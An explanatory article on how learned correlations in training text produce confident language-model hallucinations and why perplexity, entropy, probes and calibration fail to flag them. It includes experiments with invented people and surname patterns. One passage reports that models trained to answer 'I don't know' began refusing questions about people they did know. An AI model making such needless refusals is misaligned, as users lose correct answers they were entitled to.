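# Learned correlations and the difficulty of diagnosing and checking a language model's errors

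## Learned correlations, wrong answers and answers given from memory

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The models learn facts, grammar and style from statistical patterns in an enormous body of text, rather than from developers entering facts by hand. Some of those patterns lead to wrong answers. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination.

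Learned correlations are one source of hallucinations. Two things appear together so often in the training text that the model supplies one whenever the other comes up, even when the question calls for something else. The answer reads as fluently as a correct one. It is an open question how far anyone can trace its cause.

### How a language model learns from text

Training starts with a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a parameter, or weight. Kimi K3, the largest model with downloadable weights when it came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

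In the first stage, pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples. It receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every word or word part that could follow. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The usual penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual next word. If the text reads "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu" and the network gave "Honolulu" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3; at a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.7. Pre-training lowers the average penalty over all the text. In a second stage, post-training, developers refine the model on selected examples and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones.

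The pre-training penalty does not measure truth. A pattern that lowers the penalty tends to stay, whether it is a spelling rule, a fact about the world or the tendency of two names to appear in the same paragraph. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that the statistical objective of pre-training leads to errors even when the training text contains none. Their plainest example is a person's birthday, which no pattern predicts. They asked one model for Adam Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. That model had too little information to answer, whereas a learned correlation leads to errors when the model has plenty of information but uses a pattern that does not fit the question.

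### Spurious correlations, confounders and shortcuts

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) call a correlation spurious when two variables appear related but the link is a coincidence or comes from some outside variable. In their main example, surnames ending in "-kov" often go with Russian birthplaces, so a model trained on ordinary text can use the surname to guess the birthplace of a person it has no record of.

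The outside variable is called a confounder. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) describes confounders as variables that influence both the input and the thing to be predicted, and so create a link between them. In the surname case, the confounder is family origin, which affects both what people are called and where they tend to be born. A daughter of Russian emigrants may have a Russian surname even though she was born in Boston.

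For a language model it is more exact to define the term relative to a question. A spurious correlation is then a statistical association in the training data that does not reflect the relation the question asks about. An example from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, makes the point well. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" occur together very often, and for good reason: Obama worked there as a community organiser and taught law at the University of Chicago. A model that leans on this association will correctly answer a question about where he taught. If the question is where he was born, the same association yields "Chicago", and the right answer is Honolulu. Every sentence behind the error may be true, and deleting those sentences would take correct information with them. (Cheang and colleagues offer "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago"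 as the true counterpart of the false statement. It is false as well. He studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the slip suggests how readily the two names go together.)

A language model uses a shortcut when it relies on a spurious correlation instead of the fact or reasoning that would settle a question. The term comes from an older literature, mostly about image recognition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. For example, an image classifier that has learned to respond to grass may label cows correctly when they stand on grass but fail on a cow on a beach.

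Geirhos and colleagues also built a miniature version, training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the shapes were in other positions, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures with the same regularities can tell these rules apart. A high score on such a test therefore shows that the network answers questions of that kind correctly, but not how it arrives at the answers.

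The field's standard analogy for this is Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Germany in the early twentieth century that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission that included a veterinarian, a circus manager and several schoolteachers investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied who asked the questions, whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right with the questioner in view and 2 of 35 with the questioner out of sight. He had been responding to people tensing slightly as his taps approached the correct number and relaxing when he reached it. The commission had watched many correct answers without learning how Hans produced them. Pfungst found out by separating the cue from the answer, which he could do only because he suspected there was a cue.

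### Closed-book and grounded answers

Researchers who test question answering distinguish "open-book" from "closed-book" questions. *A-VERT* (Aguirre, Caso and colleagues, 2025) defines a question as open-book when the answer, or the information needed to reach it, is in the question or in accompanying text. A question is closed-book when neither is there, so the answer draws on what the model learned in training.

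If someone asks a language model "In which city was Barack Obama born?" and supplies no other text, the model gives a closed-book answer, one that comes from its parameters alone. What a model can reproduce in this way is called its parametric memory. The word "memory" can mislead, because the parameters are not a collection of passages with references attached. Each of a vast number of training examples has shifted them slightly, so if the model wrongly answers "Chicago", the answer comes with no source to check.

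The same person could paste in a biographical article that gives Obama's birthplace as Honolulu and ask the model to answer from it. The result is a grounded answer, and the reader can look for the sentence in the article that supports it. The request alone does not establish the answer's provenance, or where it actually came from, because a model could produce the same answer, "Honolulu", from parametric memory without using the article.

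### Detection, diagnosis and verification

Once a model has answered "Chicago", there are three different tasks: detecting that the answer is wrong, diagnosing why it is wrong, and verifying the answer against a source outside the model. A source that contradicts the answer also exposes the error, but most detection methods try to use only the model's own behaviour or its internal calculations. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others.

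Suppose a model answers "Chicago" when asked where a person was born, and a detector correctly flags the answer because the model names different cities when asked again. The flag does not show whether the model relied on a learned correlation or had no information about the birthplace, and a user without a biography of the person still cannot check the answer.

Now suppose the model answers "Chicago" every time and the detector doesn't flag it. A reader can still find the error by checking a reliable biography, but the biography contains nothing about the model, so the reader won't know what caused the error.

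A researcher can also find the cause of an error without knowing that the answer is wrong. They might block the path inside the network that carries information about the name "Barack Obama" to the end of the sentence, and see the model's preference for "Chicago" as his birthplace collapse. That is good evidence that the answer depends on an association with the name. But a true answer about where Obama taught law may depend on the name in the same way, so the researcher would still need to know his birthplace to tell that "Chicago" is wrong.

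Cheang and colleagues use an intervention of this kind to sort false answers into two classes. An associated hallucination is a false answer driven by a strong learned association with the question's subject, as when "Obama" leads to "Chicago". An unassociated hallucination makes little use of anything the model learned about the subject. In their example, a model with no relevant knowledge about Brenda Johnston completes a sentence about her birthplace with "Portland".

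A model's errors can also be partly diagnosed without looking inside it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models err because they lack a fact or because a stronger association overrides a fact they have. They wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists, added one detail that ruled out one of them, and asked the model to choose. Separate questions tested whether the model had the relevant facts. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ran from 2.5% to 37.2% when the two names were the only options. In many of these errors, the same model answered the separate questions correctly, so missing knowledge is a poor explanation for them. This does not establish which association took over, and Hu and colleagues present their account of competing paths as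 an interpretation of the behaviour, not as something they observed inside the models.

### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

Anyone who has a model's parameters can also examine its intermediate computations. The network is arranged in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each word or word part in the text. This list, called a hidden state, encodes what the network has computed so far about that word in its context, but a person can't read that information directly from the numbers.

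A linear probe is a simple tool for getting something out of it. A researcher collects many answers whose correctness is already known, records a hidden state for each, and fits one weight per number so that the weighted sum comes out high for wrong answers and low for right ones. For hidden-state numbers h₁ to hₙ the score is

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b,

where the w's are the fitted weights and b is a constant. The researcher then applies the same sum to new answers. A probe is itself a product of training on examples, and so has the weakness of the stars-and-moons network. It will use whatever separates the right answers from the wrong ones in its own training set, and that need not be truth.

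The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose three wrong answers have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two right answers have scores of 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong answer has the higher score in all but one (0.3 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5, which is why Cheang and colleagues describe a result of about 0.48 as close to random.

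Because AUROC is an average over pairs of right and wrong answers, a detector can have a high overall AUROC and still fail on one kind of error. Suppose there are ten wrong answers, eight from ignorance and two from shortcuts, all compared with the same set of right answers. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 on the eight and 0.5 (no better than chance) on the two has an overall AUROC of 0.82.

### What the difficulty depends on

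How much of this anyone can do depends on their access to the model and its training data. A person using a chatbot sees only its answers. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 through its programming interface, they had to rely on its stated confidence and the consistency of its answers over ten runs. Cheang and colleagues studied hidden states only in models with open weights, because commercial developers do not permit that kind of inspection. A researcher with the training data could count how often "Obama" and "Chicago" occur together, or apply influence functions, formulas that estimate how an output would change if a given training example were removed. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that transparency about training data is limited and inconsistent.

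The claim that errors from learned correlations are nearly impossible to diagnose can therefore mean two things. One is that neither the model nor its training data contains anything that would identify the cause. The other is only that common tools miss the cause and few people have the access that better tools require. Some of the most pessimistic findings don't show which is true, because they concern detecting errors rather than diagnosing them. Wang and colleagues conclude that existing detection methods "fundamentally fail" when spurious correlations are present, but they knew what caused the errors in their controlled experiments because they had put the correlation between surnames and birthplaces into the training data themselves. Diagnosis is harder when someone else trained the model, nobody outside the company has seen the data, and no one has thought to look for the correlation.

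## How a correlation in the training data becomes a wrong answer

The film director Yutaka Abe died in Kyoto. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) had the open model GPT-J complete the sentence "Yutaka Abe died in", and it ranked Tokyo first. GPT-J was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, so Kang and Choi could count how many of its documents mention Abe with each city. They found 14 with Kyoto and 43 with Tokyo.

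All 43 may be accurate, because a document about a Japanese director can mention Tokyo for many reasons without saying the director died there.

### How associations get into accurate text

People's names correlate with nationalities because families pass on both, and Wang and colleagues used this correlation in their surname experiment. Fame can also create correlations. Bell Labs belongs to Nokia, but it appears with Google in 5,167 Pile documents and with Nokia in only 1,744. When asked who owned Bell Labs, GPT-J answered "Google".

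Models also learn associations from recurring phrasings. *UniArk* (2024) tested what models predict from a sentence template with the subject left out, as in "___ was born in". The models still favored some answers over others, and this bias explained some of the errors they made when the name was restored. A famous text can also lead a model to associate an answer with a single name. Since the 1980s, psychologists have used a puzzle about a woman called Linda to show how people misjudge probabilities. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) tested models on 500 problems and found a significant bias towards the name "Linda" in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt.

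A model can also learn misleading correlations from the habits of annotators, the people who write and label training examples. In one common task, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. If annotators tend to use "not" when they write contradictions, a model can learn to look for "not" and ignore the first sentence. Better labelling can fix this kind of bias, which comes from a labelled dataset, but not bias that a model picks up in pre-training. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between the two.

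### From a name to the next word

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues give the best-known account of how a model gets from a name to a fact. They studied GPT-J and the older GPT-2, using about 1,200 sentences per model that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). In each layer of these models, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) updates each position separately.

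In the early layers, the MLPs add information at the last word part of the subject's name until the hidden state there encodes many things associated with the subject. Geva and colleagues translated that hidden state into its 50 highest-ranked words and compared them with words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. By the later layers, close to half matched. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Switching off the early MLPs cut the share of matches by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

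Information then travels to the last position in the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. Information about the relation ("is owned by") arrives first, and information about the subject follows in the middle and upper layers. Geva and colleagues found this order by blocking attention to different words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, and blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%.

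In the upper layers, attention extracts one attribute from the enriched subject. In 68% of the GPT-2 examples, the final answer ranked first among the words in what attention added to the last position in at least one layer. It ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's hidden state, so attention selects one attribute from a very large number.

A strong association can supply the wrong attribute at this point. The enriched subject contains much more than the answer to the question, and some of it is wrong. GPT-2's top words for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". For Abe, the enriched subject probably contains both Kyoto and Tokyo. If "died in" does little more than indicate that the answer is a city, the model outputs the city more strongly linked to Abe.

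Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so this explanation of the error extends their account. Cheang and colleagues later found some support for it: models produce false answers driven by an association with the subject in much the same way as correct ones. The details also differ between models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLPs play a key part in GPT-type models, but attention holds more of the factual associations in models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

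### What co-occurrence counts predict

If answers come from learned associations, accuracy should depend on how often a subject and its answer appear together. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, using several large training collections. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when 10 documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did.

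Kandpal and colleagues tested whether relevant documents in the training data affect accuracy, since questions about rare facts might simply be harder. They trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so the documents did affect accuracy. Their count of relevant documents is rough, though. When they read 300 of them, 33% contained enough to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant and the rest were no help.

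Kang and Choi examined what a model produces when it gets a fact wrong, which a low score on rare facts doesn't show. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. The share was 0% when the right answer appeared in every document that mentioned the subject, and 95% when it appeared in almost none. Much of that rise is arithmetic, and random errors would show a similar one, because a wrong answer can't be more common than a right answer that is always there, while almost any wrong answer is more common than a right answer that hardly ever appears.

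The wrong answers are better evidence. Where the right answer appeared in only about 1% of the subject's documents, GPT-J's wrong answers appeared in 26% of them on average, so it was not choosing at random from a list of cities. But the other 62% of its errors need a different explanation, and even a wrong answer that appeared often in the subject's documents may have had another cause.

### Learning the co-occurrence and missing the fact

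In these studies the right answer was often rare, but Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) showed in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that a model can miss a fact even when its training text states it repeatedly. They made up names for countries and cities and paired each city with a real animal, so that no model could already know the facts. They then trained existing models on ten wordings of each fact, in sentences such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton".

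After training, the models answered simple questions perfectly, but they gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". They had learned that the words go together but very little about how they are related. They did worse on questions that required using the facts. For example, given that Copperton is famous for its lion, Llama 3 8B had to name the animal that the capital of Andoria is famous for. It got 39% of such questions right.

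Zhang and colleagues then trained fresh copies of the models on text that conveyed the same facts indirectly. For example, a passage might give three cities a colour each and then give the colour of Andoria's capital. The right city no longer appeared with Andoria more often than the others did, so co-occurrence didn't help predict the text. Llama 3 8B's score on the two-step questions rose to 93%. When Zhang and colleagues reset parts of the network to their earlier state, they found that simple answers learned from plain statements depended mainly on the middle layers, while knowledge the models could reason with depended on the lowest third.

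This experiment used only 20 pairs of facts, and a well-known fact appears in far more varied forms in pre-training. But the ordinary training penalty helps explain the result. Suppose a director's name appears in 100 training passages, 90 of which continue with "Tokyo" and 10 with "Kyoto". If the model gives each city a probability of 0.5, the average penalty is 0.69. If it learns only that Tokyo is more common, and gives the cities probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.33. To reduce it further, the model has to learn which wordings lead to Kyoto from only ten examples.

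In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) derived a similar tendency mathematically for a simplified network. The product of how often the triggering words appear and how far the model's predictions are from the true frequencies limits how much training can adjust an association. So when the trigger is rare, training changes the parameters very little, even if the model's predictions are badly wrong.

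### When the question calls for reasoning

A model can also rely on a learned association instead of the text it is given. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked models whether one sentence followed from another. For instance, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" supports "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They then replaced the first sentence with one that didn't support the second, such as "George Bush resided in Texas".

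The models were about twice as likely to accept the unsupported conclusion if they labelled it true when asked about it separately. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pre-trained, so post-training can't be the cause of this pattern. In this example the conclusion is true, and the error is to treat it as following from the first sentence.

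When McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X", the models mostly couldn't use this kind of memory, and a second bias became stronger. They accepted false inferences 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the wording of the first sentence was rarer than that of the second. Guessing that a statement in rarer words implies one in more common words is reasonable, because rare words are often more specific; for example, anyone who sprints also runs. But the rarity of the words doesn't determine whether a particular conclusion follows.

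Such biases can make a model look much better at reasoning than it is. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85 on examples where its memory of the conclusion would lead it to the correct answer and 11 on those where it would lead it to the wrong one.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains*, built a test called EUREQA that removes helpful associations from the question. They started with a question about who produced the film "Gardener of Eden" and acted in "J. Edgar". ChatGPT correctly named Leonardo DiCaprio, but it almost always gave the same name when prompted with only the two titles and the word "actor". EUREQA therefore replaces names with labels. "J. Edgar" becomes "Film A", and identifying Film A may require first identifying another unnamed person or thing, in a chain of up to five steps.

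GPT-4 answered 76% of one-step questions and 62% of five-step questions correctly when given two worked examples. Two doctoral students with access to the underlying database averaged 95% on a sample of 50 five-step questions. Missing knowledge doesn't explain GPT-4's errors, because it still scored 62% when Li and colleagues added lists of candidates that included the right ones. In 16 of 20 errors they examined, GPT-4 had filled in a plausible but wrong name at an intermediate step. For example, one clue described the founder of a rocket company, and GPT-4 chose Elon Musk of SpaceX when the question required Jeff Bezos of Blue Origin.

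A model has more chances to go wrong on a longer chain whether or not it uses shortcuts, so the drop from 76% to 62% is weak evidence that it does. Li and colleagues' comparison of similar questions is more convincing. They found that GPT-4 did better when the answer was closer in meaning to the other names in the question, and that the number of steps made little difference once they took this into account.

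*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) later trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,109 EUREQA questions and tested it on another 682. Of the test questions, 156 used the same chain of names as a training question, so the model could have answered those correctly from memory.

### Fragments that trigger an answer

Sun and colleagues offer a description that covers most of these cases. They look at subsequences, which are sets of word parts that appear in a given order but not necessarily side by side. The association between a subsequence s in the prompt and a piece of output o is

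Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o appears, given that s is in the prompt) / P(o appears) ].

A positive Ψ means that s makes o more likely. If the subsequences act independently, the log-probability of an output is its baseline value plus the Ψ values of all the subsequences in the prompt.

In a version of Abe's case with invented numbers, Tokyo and Kyoto have the same baseline, and the name "Yutaka Abe" adds 3 to Tokyo's score and 2 to Kyoto's. If the combination "Abe … died in" adds 1.5 to Kyoto's score, Kyoto wins by 3.5 to 3. If the model has learned this rarer combination only weakly, so that it adds 0.5, Tokyo wins by 3 to 2.5 and is about 1.6 times as likely. When every association is weak, the outcome is close to chance, which is how Sun and colleagues explain errors about obscure subjects. They present the formula as an aid to intuition; real word combinations overlap and don't act independently.

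In the main example, the model has to name a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but the model produces Elton John, who was born in England. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes Elton John even more likely, because he wrote songs for the film. The word "never" doesn't weaken the association, just as "is not" didn't in the Andoria test.

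To find such triggers, Sun and colleagues replaced other parts of a prompt with random or unrelated text and checked whether the same false output returned. In one case, they asked GPT-4o to summarise a research paper from its web address, and it instead described a well-known paper about a training method called Adam. A fragment of the address was enough to make Adam reappear in the output, even among random characters or in a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the fragments they identified reproduced the false output 46.5% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for the best of the other methods that finished running.

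The researchers also compared one model, Olmo-7B, with its public training data. Fragments that reproduced an error more reliably also tended to appear with the false output in a larger share of training documents (a correlation of 0.72). This is consistent with the errors coming from co-occurrence in the data, though a correlation can't establish that.

### Why removing false statements does not solve the problem

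A filter that deleted every false sentence from the Pile could leave all 43 documents that mention Abe and Tokyo. To weaken the association by filtering, a developer would have to delete accurate documents, and Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment shows the harm that can do. Choosing a different collection of text may not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large collections and found that questions with many relevant documents in one generally had many in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

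Kang and Choi tried a milder remedy. They gave GPT-J extra training on a list of facts after removing up to half of them, starting with those whose subject and answer most often appear together. The model got better at the rare facts on the list and worse at the common ones. On facts outside the list, it did no better than when they removed facts at random. Zhang and colleagues' indirect passages were more effective, but they worked by changing how the text expressed a fact, and both versions of the text were equally true.

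Co-occurrence explains only part of what a model recalls. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) reviews recent experiments in which researchers removed or anonymised names and retrained the models. This suppressed the learning of facts, but the models still recalled some facts whose subject and answer never appeared together in the training text. One suggested explanation is that they had learned which answers are common in general, or had carried something over from related facts.

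Most of the models in these studies are now several generations old, and there are signs that stronger models depend less on raw frequency. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) asked models for the identification codes of biological and medical concepts. Gemini 1.5 Flash's wrong codes tended towards concepts that are common on the web, but GPT-4's did not. But in the 2026 test by Hu and colleagues, current models still mixed up similar scientists, often when the models had the facts to tell them apart. Nobody outside the companies can count the names in those models' training data, so outside researchers can't make the direct comparison that Kang and Choi made with the Pile.

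Models keep these associations because they are often useful. Kang and Choi tested how well associations work without a language model by picking, from the possible answers of the right kind, the one that appeared most often with the subject. This got about 60% of facts right, as many as GPT-J did. Cheang and colleagues sorted Llama 3 8B's answers by how many people visit the subject's Wikipedia page. For the least popular subjects, 5% of answers were correct and 1% were false answers driven by an association. For the most popular, the figures were 52% and 14%. A developer who weakened the associations behind these false answers would risk losing some of the correct ones.

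## Why confidence does not expose errors that follow a correlation

Many tools for detecting hallucinations measure a model's confidence and flag the answers where it is low. According to *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), the intuition is that hallucinations often occur when a model lacks the knowledge to answer reliably, and therefore has low certainty. But a learned correlation can make one answer much more probable than the others, so the model can be confident even when it has no record of the fact.

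### How detectors measure confidence

Perplexity, a common measure, comes from the probabilities that the model gave the word parts of its own answer. For an answer with N word parts, x₁ to x_N,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ].

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the two word parts of an answer, the answer has a perplexity of 1.18. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, the perplexity is 7.07, and a detector is more likely to flag the answer.

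Entropy also takes account of the words the model didn't choose. At each position, the model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, and the entropy of that spread is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over every word part v. Entropy is 0 when one word part has all the probability. It is 0.69 when two share it equally, and 4.61 when a hundred do. A variant called window entropy looks at short stretches of a longer answer, so that one uncertain name doesn't get lost among many predictable words.

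Other methods don't need the probabilities. A tester can ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and count how many answers match the most common one. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) refined this idea by grouping the answers by meaning, so that "Honolulu" and "He was born in Honolulu" count as the same answer, and computing the entropy over the groups.

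Finally, a tester can ask the model to rate its own confidence, for example from 1 to 5. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reviews earlier work and notes that the confidence that models state in words is systematically too high and a poor guide to whether an individual answer is correct.

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect arbitrary errors. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. The researchers set aside errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contain common misconceptions or its reasoning or generalisation fails systematically. A wrong answer that follows a learned correlation can also be consistent.

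### The surname calculation

Suppose that a person's surname determines their birth city with probability 0.9. In the remaining cases, chance picks the city evenly from 100, and the surname's usual city is one of them. The chance that someone comes from the surname's city is then

0.9 + 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.901.

Someone asks a model about 1,000 people who don't appear in its training text. If the model has learned the pattern exactly, it names the city most associated with each person's surname and gives each answer a probability of 0.901. About 901 of the answers are right and 99 are wrong.

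The model can use only the surname, so its confidence is the same for the 99 as for the 901. If each city's name is a single word part, every answer has a perplexity of 1.11 and an entropy of 0.78. If the tester asks ten times, the model names the surname's city about nine times, whether or not the person was born there. A detector that uses these measures to separate the wrong answers from the right ones has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing.

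The same calculation for weaker correlations gives the following figures.

| Chance that the surname determines the city | Probability of the answer | Perplexity | Entropy | Wrong answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 4.61 | 990 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 1.98 | 2.97 | 495 |
| 0.9 | 0.901 | 1.11 | 0.78 | 99 |

When the correlation is stronger, the model makes fewer errors but is more confident in each one. With no correlation, the model's low confidence is a useful warning, because nearly all its answers are wrong. At a correlation of 0.9, the model still makes 99 errors, but its confidence is no longer low enough to warn of them.

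The model is still well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy on average. It is about 90% confident and right about 90% of the time. But it lacks discrimination, the ability to tell which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) illustrates the difference with a score of 0.6 for every answer. If 60% of the answers are right, the score is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

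Adjusting a model's confidence scores to match its accuracy can leave them no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the directors of films and the performers of songs, and asked three of the models for the birthplaces of basketball players. The average confidence in wrong answers was 0.765. Ni and colleagues then adjusted the confidence scores, using answers whose correctness they knew. One standard adjustment cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.356 to 0.038, but AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, barely changed, from 0.839 to 0.837. This kind of adjustment changes the scores but keeps the answers in essentially the same order, and AUROC depends only on the order.

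When a detector is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, withholding doubtful answers also discards many right ones. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found that most detectors have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In their simulation of a detector with an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At 0.85, it still meant discarding about 28%. No threshold helps with the surname guesses, because any threshold either keeps all 1,000 answers or discards them all.

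### An experiment with 20,000 invented people

Even if confidence can't separate right guesses from wrong ones, it might show whether the model is guessing, but a strong correlation makes this harder. A model that has memorised someone's birth city can give it a probability close to 1. With no correlation, its guess for someone whose birth city it hasn't memorised has a probability of 0.01, which is easy to tell apart from 1. With the surname correlation at 0.9, that guess has a probability of 0.901, which is much closer to 1.

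Wang and colleagues tested how well detectors work as this difference shrinks. They generated profiles of 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. A number ρ (rho) between 0 and 1 set the strength of the correlation. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute linked to it. Otherwise, they picked the attribute at random from all possible values.

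Wang and colleagues trained small models, similar in design to GPT-2, on 50 differently worded descriptions of each of the first 10,000 people. They then trained the models on 30 questions and answers about each of the first 5,000. For the detection test, they took 2,000 people from the training text and changed their middle names to create people who were not in it. They asked the model where people in both groups were born, and each detector classified the answers as factual or hallucinated.

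The test counted every answer about a stranger as a hallucination, even one that named the surname's usual city. It therefore measures whether a method can detect that the model has no record of a person, which is a different task from finding the 99 wrong answers among 1,000 guesses.

Wang and colleagues tested perplexity, two entropy measures, an attention-based score and a linear probe. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but their AUROC fell sharply as ρ rose, and at 0.9 most no longer worked reasonably well. Results were similar when the researchers measured the share of hallucinations each detector caught while wrongly flagging at most 5% of factual answers. As ρ rose, the models' answers about strangers also matched the surname rule more often, which is good evidence that the correlation was responsible.

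A stranger in this test shares a first name and surname with someone in the training text, so a model might have confused the two. A second test makes that explanation less likely. Wang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, on ordinary web text mixed with the invented profiles. This time the strangers were new people, not altered versions of known ones. The detectors again did poorly when ρ was high.

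Correlations in the wording of questions had a similar effect. In another experiment, the researchers linked particular question templates to an attribute such as profession. Perplexity's AUROC was nearly 1 without this link and fell sharply as the link grew stronger.

A model's confidence could in principle separate its guesses from the facts it has memorised. If a model gave every memorised city a probability of exactly 1 and every guess 0.901, a detector with a threshold between the two would identify every guess. But trained models don't recall facts that evenly, and a small difference in probability is easily lost in the variation from one answer to the next. Even a perfect detector of guesses would flag the 901 right ones along with the 99 wrong ones.

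### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can also train a model to refuse when it has no record of the answer. Wang and colleagues added examples about unfamiliar people in which the correct reply was "I don't know". They tested the models on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people. The names in both groups came from the same distribution, so a model couldn't learn to refuse certain names.

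As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer about known people, who appeared in their training text. Models with up to about a billion parameters had the same problem as those with 100 million. Almost all the lost accuracy on known people came from needless refusals, not false answers. One would expect the models to refuse questions about known people and answer questions about unknown people if they could no longer tell the two groups apart.

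The refusal examples also had almost no effect on questions about attributes they didn't cover.

### What the theorem proves

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation using kernel regression, a simpler learning method that predicts a new point's label from the point's similarity to the training examples.

In the model, each example is a point on a sphere with a label of +1 or −1. Part of the sphere is a correlated region, where 99% of the labels are +1 in one half and 99% are −1 in the other, so position predicts the label 99% of the time. The rest is a noisy region, where each label is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and a learner can only memorise the labels one by one. The average label is therefore 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the first half of the correlated region, −0.98 in the second half and 0 in the noisy region.

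The sign of the learner's output f(x) gives the predicted label, and its size |f(x)| gives the confidence. A detector flags the answer as a hallucination if |f(x)| is below a threshold τ.

The main theorem concerns a learner that fits every training label exactly and still generalises well. After training on n examples, its average confidence over possible training sets satisfies

|f(x)| ≥ 0.98 − U for x in the correlated region, and

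|f(x)| ≤ U for x in the noisy region,

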